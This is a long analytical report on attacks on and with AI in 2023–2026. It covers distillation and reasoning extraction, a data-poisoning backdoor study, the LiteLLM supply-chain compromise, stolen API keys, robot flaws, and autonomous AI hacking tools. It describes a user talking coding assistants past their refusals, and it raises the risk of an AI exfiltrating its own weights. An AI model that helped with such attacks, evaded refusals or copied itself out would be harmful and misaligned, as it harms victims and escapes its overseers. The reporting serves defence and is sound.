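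No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. The best-known leak, of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, happened after Meta had sent the weights to outside researchers, so nobody needed to break in. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer might not notice, and an intelligence agency that had copied them would have good reason to keep it secret. Many developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an article in the AI security newsletter Multiplier, these include most of the known leading Chinese models.

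The most dependable defence is to let very few people and programs access the weights, and to control every connection out of the computers that hold them. OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* lists encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and tighter access controls among the measures for the company's flagship model of September 2026. Encryption protects a stored copy, but the computers running the model normally have to decrypt it, so an intruder on those machines could still gain access to the model.

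Strict security also slows research, because engineers need to copy, test and alter models every day. Security teams at AI companies are trying to improve protection without slowing development, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, and a separate task force is working on a version of SL5 that companies could realistically adopt. The article also considers the possibility that an AI system copies its own weights out of the company. Limits on outgoing traffic would make this harder, so money spent on stopping thieves could also reduce the risk of losing control of the AI.

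### Imitating a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights by asking the model many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. This is called distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but disputes arise when a company distills a rival's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that run large networks of such accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

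Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported further campaigns, the largest by operators that the company linked to Alibaba. The table compares that campaign with the February cases. An exchange is one request and its answer.

| Company accused | Reported | Exchanges with Claude | What the operators wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies |
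| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, tool and computer use |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning, to improve its Qwen models |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Alibaba campaign used more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 43,000 exchanges per account over three months, compared with fewer than 700 per account in the February cases. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic could connect the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning.

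The copying can be hard to spot in any single request. A request for careful, well-explained data analysis looks innocent until hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax's operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

Two of the alleged campaigns also used customers' conversations without their knowledge. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed some requests meant for its Kimi chatbot to Claude, showed customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's, and kept the answers as training data. Anthropic says DeepSeek used a similar method. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information from individuals and large companies. If Anthropic is right, these customers lost control of their data without any outsider breaking in, because they trusted the chatbot's maker.

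#### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and uses the accusations to argue for restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. It says it has high confidence in the February attributions, which it based on internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders can't easily check most of this evidence. Exame reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA issued an alert on 8 September accusing six Chinese companies of systematically collecting answers from American models since 2024. The alert makes the general accusation more credible, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's counts, and the agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own evidence.

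China has publicly rejected the allegations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also notes that American AI companies have trained models on pirated books and scraped articles, which makes their complaint about unauthorised copying less sympathetic.

It is also unclear how much the copying helped. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes the benefits as uneven. A laboratory without a good training process for some skill can improve quickly by copying a model that has the skill. But most distillation is routine work, such as using a model to clean up existing data. Exchange counts don't separate these uses, so 151 million exchanges aren't necessarily ten times as valuable as 15 million.

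These campaigns shouldn't count as hacking in the same sense as taking over a robot. The operators allegedly used false accounts and broke Anthropic's terms, but they exploited no software flaw and got answers that the service gives any customer. Some also tried to extract reasoning the companies wanted to hide, which is closer to an attack. The main harm to the public would come later, if the copied model had the original's dangerous skills but not its safeguards.

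#### Hiding the reasoning

Before a modern AI model answers a difficult question, it usually generates a long series of intermediate steps. These steps are especially useful for training another model because they contain information missing from the final answer. AI companies therefore try to hide the full steps from customers, while distillers try to trick the model into revealing them.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods reduced distillers' data collection by around 90% to 99%. In a test described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers trying to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Because the model and the safeguards both changed,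 the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the safeguards.

A low success rate helps defenders more against distillation than against prompt injection, because distillers need a great deal of data, while one successful injection may be enough to steal a password. If OpenAI's rates held in a campaign of 151 million attempts, successful extractions would fall from about 82 million to about 300,000. Those could still be useful training data, but the company would have many chances to notice the campaign and ban the accounts.

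These safeguards also block some honest customers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts its false positive rate below 0.1%. If this refers to requests, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day could wrongly flag up to 100,000 of them. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder for customers to check how it reached its answer. None of these measures stops a distiller from buying records of conversations from people with legitimate accounts, which Tom's Hardware reports is already happening.

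### Planting a backdoor in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can try to poison that text by adding documents that teach the model a backdoor. Many researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. This would make large models safer, because they train on more data and the attacker would need to plant more documents.

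*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

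The researchers wanted the model to write normally until a trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They trained three models for each combination of settings, for 72 models in total.

The researchers tested the attack by giving each model the beginnings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, so gibberish scores high. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the writing had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 or 500 on models of every size tested, where the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 by the end of training.

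The largest model had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training text. Earlier research had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1%, which for this model would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

#### Why the gibberish matters

An attacker gains little by making a model write nonsense. At worst, the service stops being useful whenever someone types the trigger, and the user can see that something is wrong. A criminal would probably prefer a model that quietly put a security flaw into a program, but the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a model to do this. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, and they leave open how much data more complex behaviour would require.

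They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. Their largest model was small compared with leading commercial models. They say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack, from planting the documents to controlling a finished product.

Other experiments in the paper suggest that the finding extends beyond gibberish. The researchers continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Whether the attack worked again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data.

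They found the same pattern with a more harmful backdoor in fine-tuning, the later stage of training on much smaller, chosen sets of examples. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse dangerous requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the company's public fine-tuning service. An attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data. Companies often buy some of it from contractors, whom an attacker might be able to infiltrate, although researchers know less about how practical that would be.

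Poisoning is a plausible but unproven danger for leading models. MuTRAP put harmful backdoors in robots' planning software, but usually by poisoning a tenth of a small dataset. That is much easier than poisoning a leading model through the web, where an attacker also has to get past the developer's filters, wait months for a new model, and find a way to put the trigger in front of it.

#### Filtering and clean training

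A developer can filter its training text, and the filter doesn't have to be right about every document. Suppose the 13-billion-weight model's training text consisted of about 155 million documents, and a filter wrongly removed one harmless document in 1,000. The developer would lose about 155,000 documents but keep 99.9% of its text. If the filter also caught at least 150 of the 250 poisoned documents, at most 100 would remain, too few for the attack that Souly and colleagues tested.

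A filter could probably catch such gibberish easily. It would have more trouble with well-written documents that taught a harmful habit, and the attacker could plant more of them. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the speed depended on how the researchers had planted it, and the extra computing power is expensive. Developers can also search a finished model for backdoors, but they don't know the trigger, and ordinary tests may never contain it. No defence has yet been shown to work reliably against every kind of poisoning, so developers need to know where their most influential data came from, especially the small sets they use for fine-tuning.

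### Malicious model files and packages

Most companies that use AI download models and free packages of ready-made code from public websites. In a supply-chain attack, someone compromises a widely used component to reach everyone who installs it. The July 2026 break-in by agents at Hugging Face, a large website for sharing AI models, made people more aware of how much software depends on such sites.

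Some file formats for downloaded AI models can contain instructions as well as numbers. Developers have often saved models with pickle, a tool in the Python programming language. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the model, and these steps can call other functions on the computer. If an attacker has added a harmful step, Python carries it out when somebody loads the file, even if they never use the model.

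Formats such as safetensors avoid this by storing only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged. They are a good defence and take little work to adopt, apart from converting older files. But some unusual models come with their own code, and a user who agrees to run it takes the same risk. A safe format also can't reveal a backdoor in the numbers themselves.

#### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a popular free package that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. A computer that runs it often holds access keys for several of those companies, which makes it an attractive target.

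Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to 19 March 2026, when attackers compromised Trivy, a scanner that developers use to look for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy as part of building new versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they believe the attackers used it to steal the credentials for publishing the package.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, directly to PyPI, the main public website for Python packages. They uploaded a second, 1.82.8, soon after. LiteLLM's public source code was clean, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack.

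The malware searched the victim's computer for passwords, cloud and database credentials, keys for logging in to other computers, and environment variables, which are stored values where programs often keep their AI access keys. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked as if it belonged to LiteLLM. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware could spread through Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of computers managed together.

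The attackers were caught partly because of a bug in their malware, which made it start copies of itself endlessly until the computer crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer. When people began discussing the attack on LiteLLM's public page, hundreds of automated accounts posted spam, and somebody using the owner's account closed the discussion.

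Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first malware report after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI runs the website and gives a timeline, and it could hardly have blocked the package before anyone had reported it. LiteLLM itself advised anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 that day to check their computers, and its *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) gives 16:00 as the time by which it and PyPI had deleted the malicious versions.

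During the attack, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. That isn't the number of victims, because one company's systems may download the same package hundreds of times a day. Some victims got LiteLLM only because another AI tool they installed depended on it. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made installation were safe, because it specified exact versions of the packages it needed. No one has published a total for the stolen keys or the money lost.

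Three days later, the same campaign reached Telnyx, another PyPI package, and the malicious versions stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. According to PyPI, the malware steals credentials from developers, and the attackers use them to put malware in those developers' own packages, which then steals credentials from more people.

Unlike the poisoning experiments, this was a real crime against a widely used AI product. The attackers didn't need to fool or alter an AI model, and their method was an ordinary one that would work on any popular package. AI mattered mainly because LiteLLM's users keep valuable keys alongside it, which made it a more attractive target.

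#### Waiting three days

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were set to fetch the newest version. It recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version of each package and a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the package's contents. If somebody changes the package, the code no longer matches and the installation fails. A developer can also set a cooldown, so that their computer ignores any version published in, for example, the last three days. Either measure would have protected a developer who already had a clean version against the malicious releases of both LiteLLM and Telnyx.

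Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises using a scanner that lets those through early. Someone has to maintain the lock files, too. Cooldowns work best if security researchers examine new packages during the delay, because if nobody checked, the malware would still be there on the fourth day.

### Running models on a stolen account

A program that uses an AI model over the internet normally sends an access key with each request, and the AI company charges the key's owner. Somebody who steals the key can use the model while the owner pays. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. The thief may also use a stolen password for the victim's cloud account, which can give access to the victim's computers as well as AI models.

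AI companies usually charge by the token, and the costs can rise quickly. If a thief uses a stolen key to generate a billion output tokens a day, at a price of $20 per million, the owner's daily bill is:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $20 = $20,000.

Google's investigators have seen much larger bills. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) summarises a November report by Google's threat intelligence group and its security company Mandiant, which handled several of these cases in 2026. The false charges passed $100,000 in a day in some cases, and reached $1 million in the worst before anyone stopped them. At $20 per million tokens, $100,000 would buy 5 billion tokens. In one case, a network of hijacked computers used leaked passwords to make millions of AI requests in about 24 hours.

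Thieves can resell the access. Google found underground shops selling advanced and jailbroken models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. A thief who sold the billion tokens in the example for $2 per million would make $2,000 a day while costing the victim $20,000. The thief pays nothing for the tokens, so even a low price is profitable. Some buyers probably also want to avoid using an account in their own name, especially if they plan to use the model for crime.

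This attack offers the clearest evidence, among the attacks on AI models described so far, that criminals are making money. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because "several" cases are too few for an estimate and Mandiant probably gets called in for the worst ones. In most of these cases the model worked as intended and the weak point was a password or key, as it is in much crime that doesn't involve AI.

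Attackers can also exploit a victim's own AI tools after breaking in. Google found that a suspected North Korean group attacking cryptocurrency companies had edited the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in the companies' shared code. When an employee opened the assistant, it automatically downloaded a backdoor. The employee trusted the tool and had no reason to suspect a settings file in their own company's code.

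The best protection against a huge bill is a hard spending limit that cuts off access when the account reaches it. A company that normally spends $300 a day could set a daily limit of $1,000, which would also cap what a thief could spend. An alert alone is much weaker, because the thief can keep spending until someone responds. If a thief is spending $100,000 a day and staff see the alert when they come in to work eight hours later, the company has already lost about $33,000.

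Companies can also use credentials that expire after a few minutes or hours, give each program its own key, and accept requests only from their own computers. These measures take time to set up, and a spending limit can shut down a company's own service. This may happen when a sudden rush of customers exceeds a limit that was set too low, and it will happen if a thief uses up the limit.

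## Attackers, their motives and the attacks on record

An attacker needs a reason to target a robot or an AI system instead of an office computer. Office computers far outnumber humanoid robots, and a thief with an office worker's password can already read her email. A robot or an AI system may offer something an ordinary computer doesn't, such as a camera that moves around a building, or it may be the easiest way into a network.

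### What attackers want

The Yarbo is a garden robot on tracks that costs about $5,000 and mows grass or clears snow. In 2026 Andreas Makris, one of the two researchers behind UniPwn, found that every Yarbo had the same root password. According to Xakep's *Исследователь нашел бэкдор и множество уязвимостей в газонокосилках-роботах* (2026), he could watch live video from the robots and read owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and home coordinates. He estimated that the flaws affected more than 11,000 robots.

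A criminal would probably want the Wi-Fi passwords first, because they could help the criminal reach the owners' computers. The criminal could also add the robots to a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that an attacker controls together and can rent out, for example to people who want to knock websites offline. A more expensive robot could be held for ransom. IOActive demonstrated this in 2018 on SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots, using malware that disrupted the robots and disabled the factory reset, so the owner couldn't fix the problem by wiping the machine.

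Spies may want to hack even a single robot if it works in a sensitive building. A robot dog at a police station carries cameras and microphones past the front desk every day, and it may also give an intruder a foothold on the station's network. Governments have worried about this for years. In 2017, the US Army told its members to stop using DJI's drones because of security concerns, according to SlashGear. The order was a precaution and doesn't show that anyone had spied through a drone.

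Saboteurs want disruption and don't need to earn anything from it. A rival company might want a production line to stop, and a hostile state might want people to get hurt. Makris said a remote operator could switch on the blades of a Yarbo robot mower and unlock the machine after somebody pressed its emergency stop. In a demonstration, he remotely drove a stranger's mower at a journalist from The Verge who was lying in front of it.

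Pranksters hack devices to get a reaction. The people who made Ecovacs vacuums shout racist abuse in 2024, for example, had no obvious way to make money from it. Pranksters are unlikely to spend months studying firmware, so their attacks depend on leaked passwords and flaws that are already public.

Researchers gain a reputation, customers for their security firms, and sometimes a reward from the maker, such as the $30,000 DJI paid. Makris published his findings before Yarbo had fixed everything because, he said, the company wasn't taking the danger seriously and called its remote access a diagnostic feature. Yarbo then announced fixes for some of the problems and promised a team to handle security reports. Publishing put pressure on the company but also revealed the flaws to criminals.

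### When an attack pays

A toy model in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) gives the value of an exploit as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. Attacks often fail, so it helps to add the chance of success. An attack then pays, on average, when:

chance of success × value per victim × number of victims > cost.

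The table applies this to two invented attacks. In one, a criminal tries to extort a factory by disabling a robot. In the other, a criminal steals Wi-Fi passwords from 20,000 home robots that share a flaw. All the figures are made up, including the assumption that AI tools cut the attacker's costs by 80%.

| Invented attack | Chance of success | Value per victim | Victims | Expected income | Cost without AI | Cost with AI |
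|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factory robot | 10% | $150,000 | 1 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| Fleet of home robots | 25% | $10 | 20,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |

Without AI, the factory attack loses $15,000 on average. The fleet attack makes $10,000, even though each home is worth only $10, because the attacker pays to find the flaw once and can use it 20,000 times. With AI, the factory attack makes $9,000 and the fleet attack makes $42,000.

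Cheaper attacks also put smaller fleets at risk. In this example, the attacker needs a fleet of 16,000 robots to break even without AI, but only 3,200 with it. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* uses similar reasoning to explain why criminals have rarely attacked software with few users. An exploit for an app with 10,000 users costs less than one for an app with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less.

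The rule ignores the risk of prison, and a spy's gain is hard to price in dollars. A criminal with limited time will also choose the most profitable target available, so a robot worth attacking can go untouched because something else pays better. The attacker's chances with the 20,000 home robots aren't independent either, since the maker may cut off access to all of them at once by fixing its cloud servers.

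#### Some real costs

In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a Chinese-speaking hacker's AI agents at work because the hacker had accidentally left the agents' control software open to the internet. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters story, says the hacker's instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly without help, and successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the AI cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in.

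The hacker needed to earn only a little over $50 from each compromised site to cover the AI bill. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents took, so it's unclear whether the hacker earned that much.

Other cost estimates are even lower. Each complete run of the research prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) used about $0.70 of AI at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite work in which AI systems recreated working exploits for published flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each. These figures cover only the AI's work, and a criminal also needs a way to make money from the attack.

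Making money from a hack may now be harder than breaking in. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes a man with almost no hacking skill who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to break into at least 14 companies. The malware research group OALABS obtained the logs of more than 1,000 of his sessions. The tools refused some requests, but he talked his way past the refusals. He had Claude rank his victims by how much ransom they might pay. One machine he broke into was connected to a bitcoin wallet worth about $4 million, but he couldn't open the encrypted file that held its keys. OALABS found no evidence that he made any money.

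### Robot testing in 2017 and 2026

These cases involved websites and company servers. Evidence about how much easier AI makes it to attack robots comes mainly from the March 2026 study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, which IOActive presents as a sequel to its own 2017 work.

In 2017 IOActive's researchers examined more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank, UBTECH, Universal Robots and Rethink Robotics. They found nearly 50 vulnerabilities and took control of some collaborative factory arms. The work required knowing how robots are built and where to look for weak points.

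In the 2026 study, the AI agent CAI started with only a product name and access to each robot. The 38 vulnerabilities it helped find were in three consumer products:

| Robot | Vulnerabilities | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | Send commands to all 267 mowers then connected to the maker's server |
| Hypershell X powered exoskeleton | 12 | Send motor commands over Bluetooth without logging in, and read the maker's support emails |
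| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Turn off the suction while the robot is attached to a window |

The researchers rated 30 of the 38 flaws as critical or high in severity, but they hadn't confirmed all of them with a working exploit. They identified two of the exoskeleton's flaws solely by reading its app's code, and they saw a data leak on the window cleaner's cloud platform only once.

The two counts are hard to compare because the 2017 robots included humanoids and factory arms, the 2026 ones were consumer gadgets, and researchers can count one badly designed login system as a single flaw or as five. The counts therefore do not establish that robots became less secure, or that an AI agent finds three times as many flaws per robot as a person.

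The time saved matters more for the cost of an attack. CAI tested the three robots in about 7 hours, almost 80% less than the estimated 33 hours specialists would have needed. The researchers who made that estimate acknowledge that they didn't measure the times under controlled conditions. A separate human team tested the exoskeleton and got similar results in about 5 hours. At that rate, people would have needed 15 hours for all three robots, and CAI would have saved only about half the time. In the invented factory example, halving the cost would just about let the attacker break even.

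The paper's abstract makes the bolder claim that finding the 38 vulnerabilities would previously have taken "months of specialized security research", which is hard to reconcile with 33 hours. The reduction in skill required may matter more than the time saved, because a tool that works from a product name could help someone who knows nothing about robots. The study doesn't test this directly, because security professionals supervised CAI.

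Most of the authors work for or with Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and a protection product called Robot Immune System. The paper argues that robots now need AI-based defences, and some of its funding came from a European Union project named after that product. IOActive's article about the study ends by inviting companies to ask about its testing services. These interests are a good reason to be careful with the claims about months and speed, but less reason to doubt that the mower let strangers in without a password, which is easy to check on the machine itself.

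The researchers decided not to request CVE numbers for any of the flaws, because they think the catalogue does little to get products fixed. They did report the flaws to the makers, and Hypershell replied that it wasn't accepting such reports.

### Attacks carried out with AI

Reports of real attacks with AI grew quickly in 2026. The public ledger *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 operations between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or plausibly may have done. It grades each by the quality of the evidence:

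- Confirmed (146 incidents): the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI, and has evidence such as usage records or recovered prompts.
- Strong (110): a credible security firm or agency infers it from traces, such as code that looks as if a language model wrote it.
- Suspected (33): AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin or second-hand.

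The grades are about whether attackers used AI, so a confirmed incident may have done no damage. In one confirmed incident, in 2024, attackers tried to deceive the password company LastPass by imitating its chief executive's voice.

The ledger has 5 incidents for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for the first ten and a half months of 2026. The AI's role also grew, from only assisting people in 2024 to carrying out attack work alone or semi-autonomously in 13 of 80 incidents in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. Analysts' reports from the time agree with this. Recorded Future (2026) judged that 2025 "was not a breakout year for AI-driven cyber operations", but by May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move to "industrial-scale" use.

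The ledger counts published reports, so some of the growth may come from investigators looking harder for AI. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 incidents. The rise from 13 to 79 is still too large to dismiss easily, particularly because governments reported similar attacks in the autumn.

#### Google's server and the FBI's alert

In its November 2026 report, Google describes the first case it has seen of hackers letting AI find and exploit flaws with no person involved. Its investigators discovered the operation through a server the operator had left exposed. As ETV Bharat explains, software on the server compared versions of popular web applications from before and after a security update, identified the flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit for it. The likely victims were owners who hadn't yet installed the update. The server also held stolen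 data, much of it apparently from French websites.

One server is limited evidence of a new era, and a note on it described the work as a pilot. A person had still set up the system and apparently chosen what kind of site to attack, so the AI did not act entirely on its own. The attack does show that, within hours of its release, an update can become dangerous to people who haven't installed it. Google also found that many AI-written exploits don't work. After two flaws in the web programming language PHP became public in October, hundreds of useless exploits appeared online, and security staff had to check them all.

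In *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, Morris reports that the intruder in an earlier Google case, from the second quarter of 2026, used an AI coding chatbot to build and run a mass password-stealing campaign in under six hours.

On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free AI tool for penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that a developer released it in July 2026 and that attackers were using it by August. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one they choose. Attackers mostly use cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that showed no obvious safeguards against this kind of work.

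Some attackers using ARTEX went from picking a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. The tool is noisy, so a company might notice it, but the company would have little time to respond. The developer took the original down in October and denied any part in the attacks. By then other people had copied it, and researchers found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels by early November, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

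Criminals and spies both use AI hacking tools. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that South Korean police arrested seven people after a gang attacked more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX, and stole about 8.2 million records. A Chinese-speaking attacker took the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean banks. Microsoft blamed a group aligned with China for an October attack through ConnectWise, a company that provides backup services.

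Press reports often exaggerate the number of victims in the ConnectWise case. Infosecurity Magazine and The Vanguard USA both write that the attackers gained access to the systems of more than 2,250 customers. But the FBI statement quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) refers to "attempted authentication", meaning the attackers tried to sign in. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, about 7% of 2,250.

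The Vanguard USA and iAfrica both cite the security company CrowdStrike but give different figures for the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda. The Vanguard USA says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days, while iAfrica says it attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. iAfrica's figure of nine is the safer minimum because it separates the organisations the group breached from those it only attacked.

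#### Switzerland

In late November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced the country's first confirmed attacks with AI agents. Its director, Florian Schütz, said four of the five attacks had succeeded. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers. Two of those three succeeded, without major disruption. The agency hasn't named the victims, and the attackers are unknown.

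The five cases are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. Some of the victims were small and medium-sized companies that came forward voluntarily, so others may have kept quiet. Four of the five attacks succeeded, but that isn't a reliable success rate, because a company is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September, but gave no count. It said the attackers were using old weaknesses, such as missing passwords and login details that programmers had left in shared code. Italy's response team saw AI agents break into many systems within a few hours.

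#### Did break-ins rise in October 2026?

Reuters asked 16 security, technology and insurance firms about their workload in October 2026. Most reported a sharp rise, and many put it between 30% and 100%. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) carries the results, which include:

| Firm | What it reported for October 2026 |
|---|---|
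| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls from regular customers |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than double its average incident volume for 2026 |
| Kroll | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% on a year earlier, with no rise in severe incidents |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% on a year earlier |
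| Sophos | No rise in incidents, but 23% more billable hours |
| Huntress | No rise in incidents |

Some of the firms counted phone calls and others counted incidents. A victim that Sygnia turned away probably called several competitors, so one break-in could produce five calls. Incident counts should be less affected by this, and most of them rose too.

Sophos and Huntress may have different customers from the firms that saw a surge. A firm with a flat count may also still have seen attacks that used AI. Huntress reported no rise, yet it found the 162 compromised ConnectWise customers, which it may have counted as one incident or a handful. Rapid7 saw many more small intrusions but no increase in severe ones, which is roughly what would happen if cheaper attacks mainly made small victims worth attacking.

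None of these figures measures how many of the break-ins involved AI. Researchers had used AI to find the PHP flaws, but the flaws gave every attacker new openings that month, with or without AI. A real rise in October seems likely, and AI tools are a plausible cause of much of it, but it is uncertain how large the rise was or whether it will last.

Some criminals apparently had more work than they could handle. Sygnia's chief executive said that when one American company agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently."

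### Attacks on AI systems and robots

Nearly all of these attackers used AI to break into something else, such as a bank, a website or a backup service. *AI Hacking Incidents* records the use of AI as a tool and doesn't break down its headline figures by target. A few of its entries concern AI systems as targets. At least three, from 2024 and early 2025, describe thieves using other people's access to AI models on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

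The Orca AI Incident Archive covers attacks on AI systems. It comes from the makers of OrcaRouter, a commercial service that connects customers to AI models. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reports that the archive held 354 records about AI agents on 23 September 2026. Many of these aren't attacks, since 85 are research and 70 concern policy. The archive found actual harm in 127 of the 354.

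Stolen credentials used to run AI at someone else's expense appear in 55 records, indirect prompt injection in 45, and control panels or other agent infrastructure left open to the internet in 40. By comparison, 51 records involve people using agents as weapons. These counts overlap because one record can fall into several categories. Mynavi News doesn't say how the 127 harmful cases are divided among the categories, so it is unclear how many of the 45 prompt injection records had a victim and how many were demonstrations.

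The best evidence is for theft of AI access. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoy computers recorded ARTEX agents searching for keys to AI models. According to The Vanguard USA, the thieves used the stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. In the cost model, the thieves' AI bill falls close to zero because the victims pay it.

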